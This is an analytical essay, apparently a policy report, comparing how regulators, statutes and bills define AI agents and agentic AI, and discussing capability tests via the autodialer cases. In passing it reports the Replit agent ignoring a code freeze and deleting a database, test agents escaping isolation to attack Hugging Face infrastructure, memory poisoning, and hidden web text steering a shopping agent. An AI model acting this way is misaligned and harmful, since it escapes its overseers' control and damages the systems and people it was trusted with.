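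The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, defines "AI agent" and "agentic AI" differently from the ICO. It describes AI agents as single systems that can perform certain tasks autonomously, so a system must have some autonomy to qualify. Agentic AI "goes further by coordinating multiple agents". A coding agent that works alone is therefore agentic AI under the ICO's definition but only an AI agent under the EDPS's. A company that followed both authorities' guidance would have to check which meaning of "agentic AI" each passage used.

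Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an AI agent as an AI system that "uses language models to achieve objectives". This definition excludes a thermostat, which has no language model, but seems to include an ordinary chatbot that helps someone write a letter. The AEPD summarises an agentic AI system as "one or more agents implementing different reasoning patterns". Darous groups this with the definitions based on several agents, although a single agent qualifies under the words "one or more".

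The European Commission's published answers on AI agents come closer to an effect test but do not require an effect. An agent must be able to take in information from its environment and then carry out actions that "may interact with or influence" that environment, for example by making function calls. The web research assistant would count as an agent for the Commission because it uses function calls to interact with websites, but it would fall outside the external-state wording because it doesn't change those websites in any way that matters. The Commission also notes that people "sometimes" use "agentic AI" for configurations of several agents. A separate Commission report on the European market, which Osmond and Jego quote, defines agentic AI more categorically as "a multi-agent system".

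Darous's own answer is the closest to NIST's. After reviewing the other authorities' definitions, he asks at what level of autonomy a language model becomes an agent, but concludes that agentic properties appear to come from an agent's ability to act and to "modify the state of its environment", including external systems and other companies' applications. Unlike NIST, he doesn't require the modification to persist. His examples of actions include calling an image-generation model, which may change nothing outside the system unless somebody saves or publishes the picture. The article surveys terminology rather than announcing a legal position, so it is hard to call this the French authority's definition.

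Singapore's 2020 model framework for AI governance, which Osmond and Jego discuss, considers human control over AI systems but doesn't define agents. Its nearest category is "human-out-of-the-loop", in which no human oversees the execution of decisions or can override the system. A thermostat might qualify if its owner couldn't switch the heating by hand, but a coding agent with a stop button would not. Singapore has since issued a framework specifically for agentic AI.

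| Source | What makes a system an AI agent | What makes it agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Acting towards goals with a degree of autonomy | Several coordinated agents |
| UK ICO | Carrying out tasks, at any level of autonomy | A language or foundation model integrated with tools |
| EDPS | Performing tasks autonomously | Several coordinated agents |
| Spanish AEPD | Using language models to achieve objectives | One or more agents |
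| European Commission's answers | Actions that may interact with or influence the environment | Sometimes, several agents |
| Darous | Acting on and modifying the environment | The same ability to act and modify |
| Singapore, 2020 | No definition; the nearest category depends on the absence of human oversight | No definition |

Government bodies in New Zealand and Australia chose different elements again. New Zealand's business ministry, as Osmond and Jego quote it, describes agentic AI as performing tasks for a user or another system by "designing its workflow and using available tools". This resembles Anthropic's distinction between agents and fixed workflows, and it separates the two retrieval systems among the test cases, since the web research assistant designs its own search while the company document assistant follows a sequence set by a programmer. The New South Wales government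 requires much more of an agent, which must identify tasks to achieve a goal, make decisions, act, and be a system that "adapts continuously through learning".

None of these definitions depends on whether the user has authorised the system to act for them. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* describes a nonprofit's proposal to treat authorisation as a separate dimension, called "agentiality", alongside how well a system can pursue complex goals with little supervision. This might matter because two shopping agents could have the same tools and independence, but only one might have its user's permission to spend money. New Zealand's phrase about performing tasks on behalf of a user is close to this idea but does not make clear whether permission is required.

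### Does the guidance confuse models with systems?

Osmond and Jego argue that all the definitions they examined contain technical mistakes. They compared eleven texts with documentation from six companies that build agents: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. Most of the eleven come from governments or intergovernmental bodies, but one is an academic working paper about agents designed to obey treaties, and another is a press release from the Bank of Singapore. Besides the emphasis on several agents, they object to levels of autonomy, to language that makes software sound like a thinking person, and to claims that agents learn as they work.

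Osmond and Jego's most persuasive criticism is about learning. Deployed agents usually run on a model whose parameters no longer change. Their apparent memory is earlier text that the scaffold stores and later puts back into the model's input. Taken literally, the New South Wales definition would therefore exclude most agents on the market. But Osmond and Jego go too far when they conclude that such a system "has not changed at all". The memory attack that Anthropic described to NIST works because saved text changes what the agent does later. A regulator deciding when to retest an agent has reason to care about such changes in behavior, even though the parameters are the same.

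Their objection to human-like language is weaker. They worry that words such as "reason" and "decide" will lead regulators to govern a machine's imagined judgement instead of the permissions that people gave it. That could happen, but it isn't inevitable. ISO/IEC uses similar words throughout its standard and explains in the introduction that it doesn't intend to anthropomorphise AI systems. The ICO's warning about agents whose purposes are "too wide" can also be read naturally as being about organisations rather than machines, since organisations choose the purposes for which they use personal data and can choose them too broadly.

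Osmond and Jego's most general criticism is that legal definitions "consistently" confuse a model's capabilities with the architecture of the system around it. The distinction matters because even a very capable model can do nothing in a database it isn't connected to. But they argue this only against the G7 and the OECD. The G7's principles single out "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems" for scrutiny, whereas Osmond and Jego think the loop and the tools make a system an agent. But they also say that the G7 has no separate category for agentic AI. Its focus on the most advanced models therefore looks like a judgement about which models are dangerous, for instance because someone could misuse them, rather than a mistaken theory of agents.

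Several of the other texts do describe architecture, and Osmond and Jego credit the ICO and New Zealand with recognising that agents depend on tools. For some bodies, they used old or general documents when newer and more specific ones existed. Their survey is dated 31 March 2026, but it takes NIST's position from a 2023 risk framework rather than the January request, whose wording about scaffolding and tools is close to what they want regulators to write. For the OECD, they used its general recommendation on AI, although its working paper on agents had come out six weeks before the survey.

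They also understate how much the model matters. In their view, the developer's instructions and the tool permissions "strictly" bound an agent's behaviour. Permissions can do that if the surrounding software enforces them, but instructions can't, as the failed freeze in the Replit case showed. Within its permissions, an agent's behaviour depends heavily on the model. If a company replaces a weak model with a strong one and leaves the scaffold alone, the agent may complete a task it used to give up on, or find a harmful route that the weaker model never found. A regulator would need to know about both the model and the system, so a definition that mentions capability isn't necessarily confused.

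Osmond and Jego's own definition has some of the faults they find elsewhere. They define an agentic system as one that pursues goals by "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions" and adapts its behaviour to human feedback, which is much the same vocabulary they criticise in government guidance. The definition omits the execution loop they consider decisive. It also describes the system as "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". If a regulator treated that phrase as a condition, the Replit agent would have stopped being agentic AI when it ignored the freeze and began to do harm.

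## How do statutes and bills define AI agents?

US law has defined software agents for more than 25 years. In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states to adopt, finished the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). The act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action", or to respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". Nearly every state has enacted UETA, and a Maine Legislature bill repeats the definition word for word. In June 2000 Congress put almost the same definition into the federal E-SIGN Act.

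### Electronic agents in contract law

UETA's drafters wanted to remove doubt about whether computers could form a contract. A contract normally requires both sides to intend to agree, and it wasn't obvious who intended anything when one company's computer sent an order and another's accepted it. Companies that traded this way in the 1990s had usually settled the terms in advance. UETA went further and let two electronic agents form a new contract even if no individual knew about it. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from the people who program and use the machines.

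One of their examples is a carmaker whose computer orders parts automatically. If the supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges the shipment, both sides of the deal are automated. If an employee of the supplier reviews the order before accepting it, only the carmaker's side is automated. The shopping agent among the six test systems is an electronic agent because it orders and pays without a final confirmation. A version that filled a basket and waited for its user to press "buy" would be more like the supplier whose employee reviews the order.

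E-SIGN's definition, in the U.S. Code, adds that nobody reviews the action "at the time of the action or response". This wording is useful for AI agents because a person is nearly always involved at some point. The shopping agent's user, for example, sets a price limit beforehand and may read the card statement afterwards. A company could argue that either counts as review if the definition didn't specify the time, but E-SIGN excludes the agent only if someone checks the purchase as it is made.

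Taken alone, the definition is extremely broad. It covers the thermostat, which switches on the heating without anyone's review, and the company document assistant, which responds to a typed question, which is an electronic record. This breadth causes no trouble in UETA and E-SIGN because they apply only to transactions, meaning dealings between two or more persons in business, consumer or similar affairs. A thermostat makes no contracts, so calling it an electronic agent has no effect under either law. The coding agent is also an electronic agent, but if it deletes its owner's database, neither law applies because the deletion isn't a transaction. A legislator who copied the definition into a safety statute would have to replace the limit to transactions with another limit.

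The definition has lasted because it depends on the absence of a person, not on a particular technique. UETA's drafters assumed that programs would follow preset instructions, but they also foresaw programs that could learn and rewrite their own instructions, and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. The same idea appeared in other countries. A bill in Lesotho, for example, defined an automated message system as one that initiates actions or responds to communications without a party's review or intervention.

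It is harder to determine who is responsible for what an electronic agent does. The drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool, and the person who employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. E-SIGN, a federal statute, prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Other law determines whether the action is attributable to that person. This is easy to decide for a program that reorders parts when stock falls below a fixed number, because the owner could have predicted the order. It is much harder when text hidden on a web page leads a shopping agent to buy from a dishonest seller. The shopping agent still meets the definition of an electronic agent, but the definition doesn't determine who bears the loss.

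### The EU AI Act's effect clause

The EU AI Act has a deliberately broad definition of an AI system but no equivalent of the electronic agent. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before there was much of a market for agents built on language models. Most of the Act's obligations depend on what people use a system for. An employer that uses an agent to screen job applicants therefore has much the same obligations as one that uses simpler AI software for the same purpose.

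The EU AI Act covers agents through its definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), which requires the system to infer from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The Act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, but not actions. The omission makes little difference, because a tool call is also an output and influences an environment when the scaffold carries it out.

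Article 3(1) and NIST's external-state wording both look at what happens outside the system, but the Act requires far less.

| | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | NIST's external-state wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the system produces | Any output, including content and recommendations | An action |
| What that must be able to do | Influence a physical or virtual environment | Affect the state of things outside the system |
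| How long the effect must last | No requirement | The change must persist |

The company document assistant fails NIST's test but meets Article 3(1), because an employee may rely on its answer when deciding whether to pay an invoice, and that is enough influence. It is hard to think of a useful system that would fail the Act's effect clause, since its outputs could never reach any person or machine.

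The word "infer" excludes much more than the effect clause does. A simple thermostat influences a physical environment, but it isn't an AI system under the Act because it applies a fixed rule and infers nothing. The Act does cover a document assistant that changes nothing. This is sensible for a law about AI in general, but it means the effect clause can't separate agents from other AI systems. The Commission's published answers on agents don't narrow the clause, because they also include actions that "may interact with or influence" an environment.

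Other legislators have used the same formula. South Korea's AI Basic Act refers to outputs that influence real and virtual environments. California's definition of AI, adopted in 2024 and based mainly on the OECD's, includes the words "influence physical or virtual environments". Because this wording defines AI in general, a California legislator who wanted to single out agents would need an additional test.

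### California's attempt to define agentic AI

Senator Christopher Cabaldon's bill SB 1106 would have put such a test into California law. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, wrote that it would be the first US law, federal or state, to define agentic AI. Cabaldon used "agentic AI" as a synonym for AI agents. He argued that without a way to tell different kinds of AI apart, the Legislature could regulate some tools too heavily and others too lightly.

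SB 1106 would have had little immediate effect and given private companies no new duties. California's Office of Emergency Services already analyses the threats that generative AI may pose to critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, and the bill would have required its recommendations to take agentic AI into account. As later amended, the bill would also have added agentic AI to the state's annual inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. It would have placed the definition in a law on disclosing training data as well, without changing that law's substance.

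The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was more concerned about later statutes that might borrow the definition. Within eighteen months of taking effect, California's definition of AI had appeared in 13 code sections. The committee's analysis recommends making such umbrella terms simple and broad, since legislators can easily narrow one for a particular law by adding a term such as "covered AI system". If they forget to do so, a broad definition that does no harm in an inventory could be burdensome in a statute with penalties.

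#### The June text and its critics

The version of 11 June 2026 defined agentic AI as "stochastic" AI that was capable of three things, either alone or together with other agentic AI. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part, so the same input can produce different outputs. The system had to be capable of all of the following:

- working towards multistep or abstract objectives by breaking them into tasks or delegating them
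- carrying out actions, for example by running code, using external tools, making purchases or logging in to accounts
- "egressing the network or shell" of the system or its user

Network egress normally means sending traffic out of a network. A shell is a program that passes typed commands to a computer's operating system. People commonly refer to "shell access" but not to "egressing" a shell, and it's unclear what a system would have to do to meet that part of the condition.

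CAIDP supported the bill on condition that the Legislature change the definition. It objected that "stochastic" describes how current language models work and would exempt other agents that are just as risky. An enforcement agency would also have to establish how stochastic a system was before applying any rule. The objection is strengthened by the fact that randomness is partly a setting. Developers can make a language model choose the most likely next word every time, which removes most of the variation in its output. A company could then argue that its agent was no longer agentic AI, even though the agent could still do everything it did before.

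CAIDP also objected to the requirement that a system have all three capabilities. An agent that carried out tasks and used outside services on its own would still fall outside the definition if it couldn't leave its network. An agent running entirely inside a company's internal network could delete the company's customer records without sending anything out. The committee's analysis cites the Replit deletion as an example of what can go wrong with agents, but a confined agent could do the same thing without meeting the June definition.

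CAIDP's alternative removes "stochastic" and joins its list of activities with "or", so any one is enough. But it requires "multiple coordinated AI agents", which would exclude a coding agent that worked alone, however much external state it could change. CAIDP proposed this even though it had criticised the June text for leaving out capable systems that lacked one listed feature. The alternative also depends on the term "AI agents", so a court would need to know what an agent is before it could identify agentic AI.

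The committee's staff suggested a shorter definition based on the OECD's work. It covers systems of "one or more agents" that can break down tasks, adapt to changing conditions, and select, direct or carry out actions to achieve complex objectives. The words "one or more" avoid the gap in CAIDP's definition, and "autonomously or semi-autonomously" means a company can't avoid coverage just by having a person approve some of the steps. The staff definition is also circular, because it defines agentic AI in terms of agents. It doesn't require any lasting change to the outside world, so an agent that only looked things up could meet it.

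#### The July amendment

On 1 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection voted 12 to 0 for a definition that Cabaldon had supplied, instead of either alternative. The amended bill, which appeared the next day, covered an AI system that "can act in the world", can work towards multistep or abstract goals on its own by splitting them up or delegating them, and adjusts its behaviour to results without waiting for the user's instruction or consent.

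This version answered most of CAIDP's complaints. It dropped "stochastic" and made running code, using tools, making purchases and logging in examples of acting in the world. It still required a system to do three things at once, but leaving a network was no longer one of them.

The list of examples ends with the words "or operating outside its own", with no noun after them. The drafters may have meant "environment", "network" or "system". The gap wouldn't have made the definition unusable, because the list only gives examples, but the choice of noun could have affected what the phrase covered. An agent that edits another department's files on the same company network operates outside its own system but not outside its own network.

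"Act in the world" sounds like an effect test, but it is much looser than NIST's. One of the examples is "using external tools", which includes web search. The web research assistant would therefore count as acting in the world when it ran a search, even though the search changed nothing there.

All four wordings exclude the company document assistant, the code-suggestion tool and the thermostat, none of which chooses its own steps or consists of several agents. The wordings differ on the other three test systems.

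| | June text | CAIDP's alternative | Staff suggestion | July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Web research assistant** | Covered | Not covered if it works alone | Covered | Covered |
| **Coding agent** | Covered only if it can leave its network or shell | Not covered if it works alone | Covered | Covered |
| **Shopping agent** | Covered | Not covered if it works alone | Covered | Covered |

The first two rows show the problem with the June text. It would have covered a research assistant that can't change anything, because the assistant connects to the web, but it might not have covered a coding agent that can rewrite a company's files from inside its network.

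#### The exclusion and its "and"

The July text also excluded any system that responds only to its user's direct prompts and instructions and "lacks network egress or shell access". A system had to meet both conditions to be excluded. A chatbot that waits for each question but can search the web doesn't meet the second, because a web search sends traffic out of the network.

Such a chatbot wouldn't necessarily be agentic AI, because it would still have to meet the main definition. A system that only answers direct prompts doesn't pursue goals without waiting for instructions, so it already fails that definition, and on this reading the exclusion is redundant.

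A redundant exclusion can still cause trouble, because courts generally assume that every provision in a statute has a purpose. A judge might therefore infer from the exclusion's mention of network access that the drafters meant to cover prompt-driven systems that have it. That would include ordinary chatbots with web search.

The exclusion could also remove too much, depending on what "only responds to direct prompts" means. Most agents start work when somebody gives them a task. For example, a payroll agent might edit salary records through a fixed set of internal tools, with no shell and no connection beyond the company's network. When an employee tells it to correct last month's errors, it works out the steps and makes the changes. If that counts as responding to a direct prompt, the agent meets both conditions and is excluded, even though it can alter every salary in the company. A better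 exclusion would depend on whether the user specifies each action or only the result.

Replacing "and" with "or" would have made this worse by excluding any agent without network egress or shell access, even one that ran for days without instructions. The remaining "or", in "lacks network egress or shell access", is ambiguous. The phrase most naturally means that an excluded system has neither, but it could also describe a system that has only one, such as a shopping agent that can reach the web but has no shell. If the agent's maker also argued that it only responds to prompts, the definition might not cover the agent, even though "making purchases" is one of the definition's own examples.

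Under the definition in the GUARD Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, an AI chatbot must accept open-ended input and produce responses that its developer or operator has not fully determined in advance. These criteria don't mention actions, so they don't separate chatbots from agents either. A shopping agent that takes requests in a chat window would seem to meet both, so one product could be a chatbot under one law and an agent under another. This is no problem if the laws address different harms, but drafters can't assume that a chatbot isn't also an agent.

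#### The end of the bill

Nobody registered opposition to SB 1106 with the privacy committee, and the bill went next to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills' costs. That committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) lists the result on 13 August as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. The committee also held an AI bill on critical infrastructure that day, but passed one on automated decision systems and, with amendments, one on AI standards.

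The hold in effect ended the bill, because the Legislature was in the last weeks of its two-year session and California doesn't carry unfinished bills into the next one. The Senate had passed SB 1106 by 39 to 0 before the June and July amendments, so that vote is not evidence of support for either definition.

### Agents defined by a user's permission

None of the California texts required the user to have authorised the agent, but a federal bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), makes that authorisation central. Senator Mark Warner's office published it as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. Its main term is "custodial user agent", a software-based agent that a user has "expressly authorized" to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. The arrangement must be "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". A large platform is one with more than 50 million US customers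 or subscribers in any month of the past year.

Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the U.S. Senate's record (2026). It was still in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed the introduced version later that month. That version kept the custodial user agent as its central idea. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

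The draft's purpose explains its unusual definition. Users would have a right to choose an agent to shop, post or change account settings for them, and large platforms would have to give that agent access on the same terms as the user. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes these provisions as essentially portability and interoperability requirements, which are familiar tools of competition policy. They would stop a platform from forcing its customers to use the platform's own agent. For that purpose, whether an agent has permission matters more than how capable or independent it is.

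*Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) traces the idea to a bill Senator Mark Warner has introduced since 2019, which would let people appoint a trusted service to manage their privacy and account settings on social media. The announcement also describes an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts "autonomously or according to preestablished rules" in pursuit of a goal, which would cover a thermostat. The draft bill omits this description and doesn't require a custodial user agent to contain AI. A script that cancels unwanted subscriptions could qualify if its user had authorised it properly.

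The permission test classifies agents differently from the other tests. Suppose a user authorises an agent only to read their order history on a large shopping site. The agent changes nothing, so it does not meet NIST's external-state wording, but it is a custodial user agent because it interacts with the platform on the user's behalf. The coding agent is not one if it works only on a programmer's own files. The shopping agent is one when it buys from a very large retailer with its user's express permission, but not when it makes the same purchase from a small shop with the same tools, model and independence.

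This is a reasonable way to decide which agents a platform must admit, and the draft also imposes duties on those agents. A custodial user agent must protect the user's data, keep real-time records of its actions and avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense. A summary from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) compares these duties to those of a fiduciary, who is legally required to put another person's interests first. Software can't pay a fine or appear in court, so the draft requires the agent's provider to take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent complies. The provider must also register with the Federal Trade Commission.

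A definition based on permission covers dangerous agents less well. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner cited a recent attack when he introduced the bill. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack. No consumer had authorised them to use a platform, so they weren't custodial user agents, and the duties of that status would not have applied.

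*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a separate bill that would address that kind of danger by requiring secure testing of the most advanced AI *models* before deployment. Under the package, an agent's access to platforms would depend on permission, while testing requirements would depend on the capability of the underlying model. A single definition of "agent" would have served both purposes badly, because a definition based on permission would miss an agent that had escaped its developer's control, and one based on advanced capability could deny a simple but useful shopping agent access to a platform.

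The wording of the permission test still leaves some cases in doubt. For example, an agent with valid permission to buy groceries might order a television. If "scope-limited" describes how the agent must behave, a provider could argue that the agent stopped being a custodial user agent when it exceeded its permission. The user would then lose the protection of the agent's duties when they most need it. The term is better read as describing the authorisation. On that reading, the agent still meets the definition, and it has breached a duty because the draft separately forbids it to act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

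Sub-agents raise a similar difficulty. The draft bars a custodial user agent from passing its authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" unless the user has expressly and specifically agreed. If "operated by another entity" applies to the whole list, a shopping agent may start its own sub-agent to compare prices without the user's agreement. If the phrase applies only to the last item, the user might have to approve each sub-agent, which would defeat much of the purpose of delegating.

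Many shopping agents also work by controlling a browser as if they were the user. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill is written on the assumption that agents will enter through a separate interface, where a platform can recognise them and cut off their access, and it doesn't address browser control. An agent that used the ordinary website might still meet the definition, since it would be interacting with the platform for its user, but the platform might not know it was there.

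S. 5051 doesn't replace the older law of electronic agents. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. The firm gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that produces a much more expensive booking than the user expected. E-SIGN prevents the hotel or the user from rejecting the contract merely because software made it, and S. 5051 might require a large booking platform to give the agent access. Whether the user must pay for the room would still depend on contract, agency and payment law.

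## What happens when the test is what a system is capable of?

NIST's external-state wording and SB 1106's June list of conditions both ask what a system is "capable of", and the phrase is ambiguous. Someone who says that an AI system can delete a database may mean any of four things:

- **Skill.** The model can work out which command would delete the database.
- **Scaffold.** The software around the model includes a tool that carries out such commands.
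- **Permissions.** The account that the tool uses has the right to delete records, so the deletion lies within the agent's action space.
- **Record.** The system has deleted a database before.

Official texts and policy papers use "capability" in more than one sense. The EU AI Act refers to capabilities that evaluators measure with benchmarks, meaning skills. CNAS, in its response to NIST, writes that the line between chatbots and agents can blur "as capabilities are added", meaning additions such as tools and memory.

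An agent normally needs the skill, the tool and the permission before it can delete anything. A logged deletion shows that it had all three at the time. An empty log is only weak evidence that it lacked one of them, because the agent may never have had a reason to delete anything.

### One model in two products

Suppose a company uses the same language model in two of the test systems, the document assistant and the coding agent. An employee asks the document assistant how to clear out last year's invoices, and the model writes a command that would delete the folder, which the employee sees as a line of text. In the coding agent, the model could write the same command as part of a tool call, and the scaffold would run it.

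| Meaning of "capable" | Document assistant | Coding agent | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Can write a working delete command | The same | The model's developer or an outside evaluator |
| Scaffold | Runs one search and displays an answer | Runs commands and edits files in a loop | Whoever built the scaffold |
| Permissions | May read the company's files | May read and change the program's files | The company's system administrator |
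| Record | Past answers | Past edits and commands | Whoever keeps the logs |

A test of the model's skill must give the same result for the coding agent and the document assistant, because they contain the same model. No threshold on that test can include the coding agent and exclude the assistant.

Osmond and Jego make a related objection to the G7's code of conduct, which warns about "self-replicating" models. They argue that a model can't copy itself. It can only write a script that copies files, which something outside the model has to run. They are right about the mechanism, but scaffolds that run scripts are now ordinary products, so a regulator still has good reason to ask whether a model could write a working script.

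Skill is also hard to measure apart from the scaffold, the software around a model, because the same model can look more or less skilled with different scaffolds. Reid and colleagues note that some parts of a scaffold expand what a model can do, while others, such as memory and planning modules, help it perform better.

### Thresholds for models

Two laws already set thresholds for models based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times as high, at 10²⁶.

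Both laws are meant to identify models that could cause very serious harm across many different products. Developers of models above the EU threshold must evaluate them and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to skill. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement in agents to targeted training, for example on tasks whose results a computer can check. Two models with the same training compute may therefore differ greatly in how well they work as agents.

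Neither law uses its compute threshold to identify agents, and the thresholds would identify them poorly because the compute figure doesn't change when a business connects tools to the model. A model above the threshold may run in a document assistant that changes nothing, while a smaller model below it may run in a loop with write access to every customer record.

The European Commission can also take a more flexible route and designate a model individually. It says that a model's level of autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Act's explanation of this power, on the Commission's *Recital 111* page, lists these factors alongside others such as the number of users.

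These criteria come closer to describing agents, but they still classify models. "The tools it has access to" is an odd property to attribute to a model, since whoever builds a product usually chooses its tools. The phrase makes most sense for tools that the model's developer supplies with it. Even then, designation adds duties for that developer and doesn't determine which products built on the model are agents.

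### The case for testing capability

An evaluator can check a system's capability before anyone deploys it, by giving it a task in a test environment and seeing whether it succeeds. The result doesn't depend on the deployer's description of the system's permissions, which may be wrong or incomplete. What a system is permitted to reach can also differ from what it actually reaches, as in the attack on Hugging Face that Davis Wright Tremaine describes. A list of permissions is therefore a better guide to what a weak model can do than to what a strong one can.

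Osmond and Jego doubt that conventional testing works for agents. They argue that it compares a fixed output with a known answer, whereas an agent may take different steps on every run. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to show that an agent will always behave safely, but less of one for a capability test, which only has to show that the agent can reach a certain result. For example, an evaluator can check whether a broken program now works without having predicted how the agent would fix it.

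Evaluators already measure agents by what they can do. Reid and colleagues reproduce results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of tasks that agents can complete with an 80% success rate. METR measures length by how long the tasks take human professionals. Most of the tasks involve software, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents are less dependable in fields where nobody can check results quickly, such as law. Calling a system "capable" therefore means little without naming the task.

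The required success rate matters too. A rate of 80% may be sensible for a company deciding whether to rely on an agent, but it is far too high for identifying dangers. An agent that succeeds at a harmful task once in a hundred attempts on average has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. If a statute uses "capable of" without giving a success rate, whoever runs the test chooses one.

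Passing a test shows that the system can do the task, at least under the test's conditions, but failing doesn't prove that it can't, because the evaluator may have used a poor scaffold or stopped too early.

### The autodialer cases

US courts have spent years interpreting similar wording. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. It defines one as equipment that "has the capacity" to "store or produce" phone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. Penalties can reach $1,500 per call, so companies have had good reason to argue about what "capacity" means.

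In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) interpreted capacity to include functions that equipment could gain through additional software. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that interpretation in *ACA Int'l v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (2018). A smartphone can become an autodialer if its owner downloads the right app, so the FCC's interpretation would have covered every smartphone. Ordinary people could have broken federal law by texting an acquaintance who hadn't agreed to it. The court thought that whether a function counts as a capacity depends on how much someone must modify the equipment to use it.

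The Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) narrowed the definition in another way. Facebook had sent automated login alerts to Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account, because its database linked his number to someone else's account. Duguid argued that equipment was an autodialer if it could store numbers and dial them. The justices unanimously held that the equipment must be able to use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers. Duguid's interpretation would have covered "virtually all modern cell phones".

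Both decisions kept ordinary phones outside the statute. The D.C. Circuit did so by limiting how much modification equipment could need and still count as having the capacity, and the Supreme Court did so by specifying what the equipment must have the capacity to do.

The Supreme Court's solution was precise, but it tied the law to an ageing technique. Shanor explains in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* that the autodialer ban no longer covered predictive dialers, which call targeted customers from stored data and were by then the dominant technology. Duguid had warned that number generators would soon be outdated, and the Court replied that it could not rewrite the act. The law firm Steptoe reports in *Seventh Circuit Issues First in the Nation Appellate Court Decision* (2026) that the overwhelming majority of plaintiffs have since relied on other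 parts of the act, such as its rules on prerecorded messages.

#### What counts as the system, and what counts as using it

The Third Circuit's *Panzarella v. Navient Solutions, Inc.* (2022) concerned a system with several parts. Navient, a student loan servicer, had called the mother and brother of a borrower who was behind on his payments. Its dialing software worked with a database server that could generate random numbers, although the numbers Navient stored there came from its own account records. The trial court judged the dialing software without the server. The appeals court said this was a mistake, because the statute covers all the devices a company uses together to make its calls. It did not matter that Microsoft had developed the server software or that the server ran on separate hardware.

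Navient (2022) objected that if a built-in ability to generate numbers were enough, the act would cover every server in the world, since they all have that ability.

The Third Circuit separated the definition of an autodialer from the prohibition on using one. Equipment meets the definition if it has the present capacity to generate random or sequential numbers and dial them, but a company breaks the law only if it uses that capacity to make the call. Navient won because it had not made its calls that way, so the court did not decide whether its system was an autodialer.

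The court gave the example of a machine that dials random numbers in automatic mode and a company's customers in list mode. The machine is an autodialer in both modes, but only the calls made in automatic mode can break this rule. The court thought the broad definition stopped telemarketers from escaping the act with technical arguments about how their equipment worked, while the narrow prohibition left legitimate calls alone. A concurring judge read *Duguid* as requiring equipment to actually use a number generator and argued that Congress could have achieved the same result with a narrower definition. *TCPA Turnstile*, an update from the law firm Vedder Price, reports that in September 2025 the Third Circuit reaffirmed its earlier autodialer holding.

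### How far "capable of" should stretch

Most chatbots could be turned into agents, roughly as smartphones could be turned into autodialers. A programmer might need only an afternoon to give the company document assistant a tool for deleting files. If "capable of" covers everything a system could do after such a change, the assistant is already an agent, and the test excludes almost nothing.

The D.C. Circuit's approach offers a more workable limit. A tool that a user can turn on in the settings should count, because the system needs hardly any modification, but one that somebody would have to write and install should count only after they do so. A statute should mention the cases in between, such as a product that accepts add-ons from other companies.

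The phone's owner had to install the autodialing app, but a coding agent with a command line and an internet connection may be able to download or write a program and then run it. If the agent can add a function without anyone's help, that function should count as part of its present capacity, even though it isn't on any list of tools.

*Panzarella* is useful because the parts of an agent often come from different companies. The model only produces text, the scaffold only passes messages, and the database only carries out commands, so a regulator who examined each part alone would conclude that nobody had built an agent. Judging the parts together avoids that conclusion.

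Navient's objection still needs an answer, because the document assistant also runs on a computer that can delete files. A sensible rule would count a function only if the model's output can trigger it. The coding agent can start a deletion with a tool call, but the document assistant's scaffold only displays what the model writes, so a delete command would not run.

The distinction between having a capacity and using it can apply to only some legal duties. Suppose a coding product has one mode that reads files and another that edits them. A law could class the product as an agent in both modes but require human approval only for edits. A duty to test the product before release has to depend on capacity alone, because nobody has used the product yet. An overly broad definition therefore burdens even companies whose customers never turn on the editing mode.

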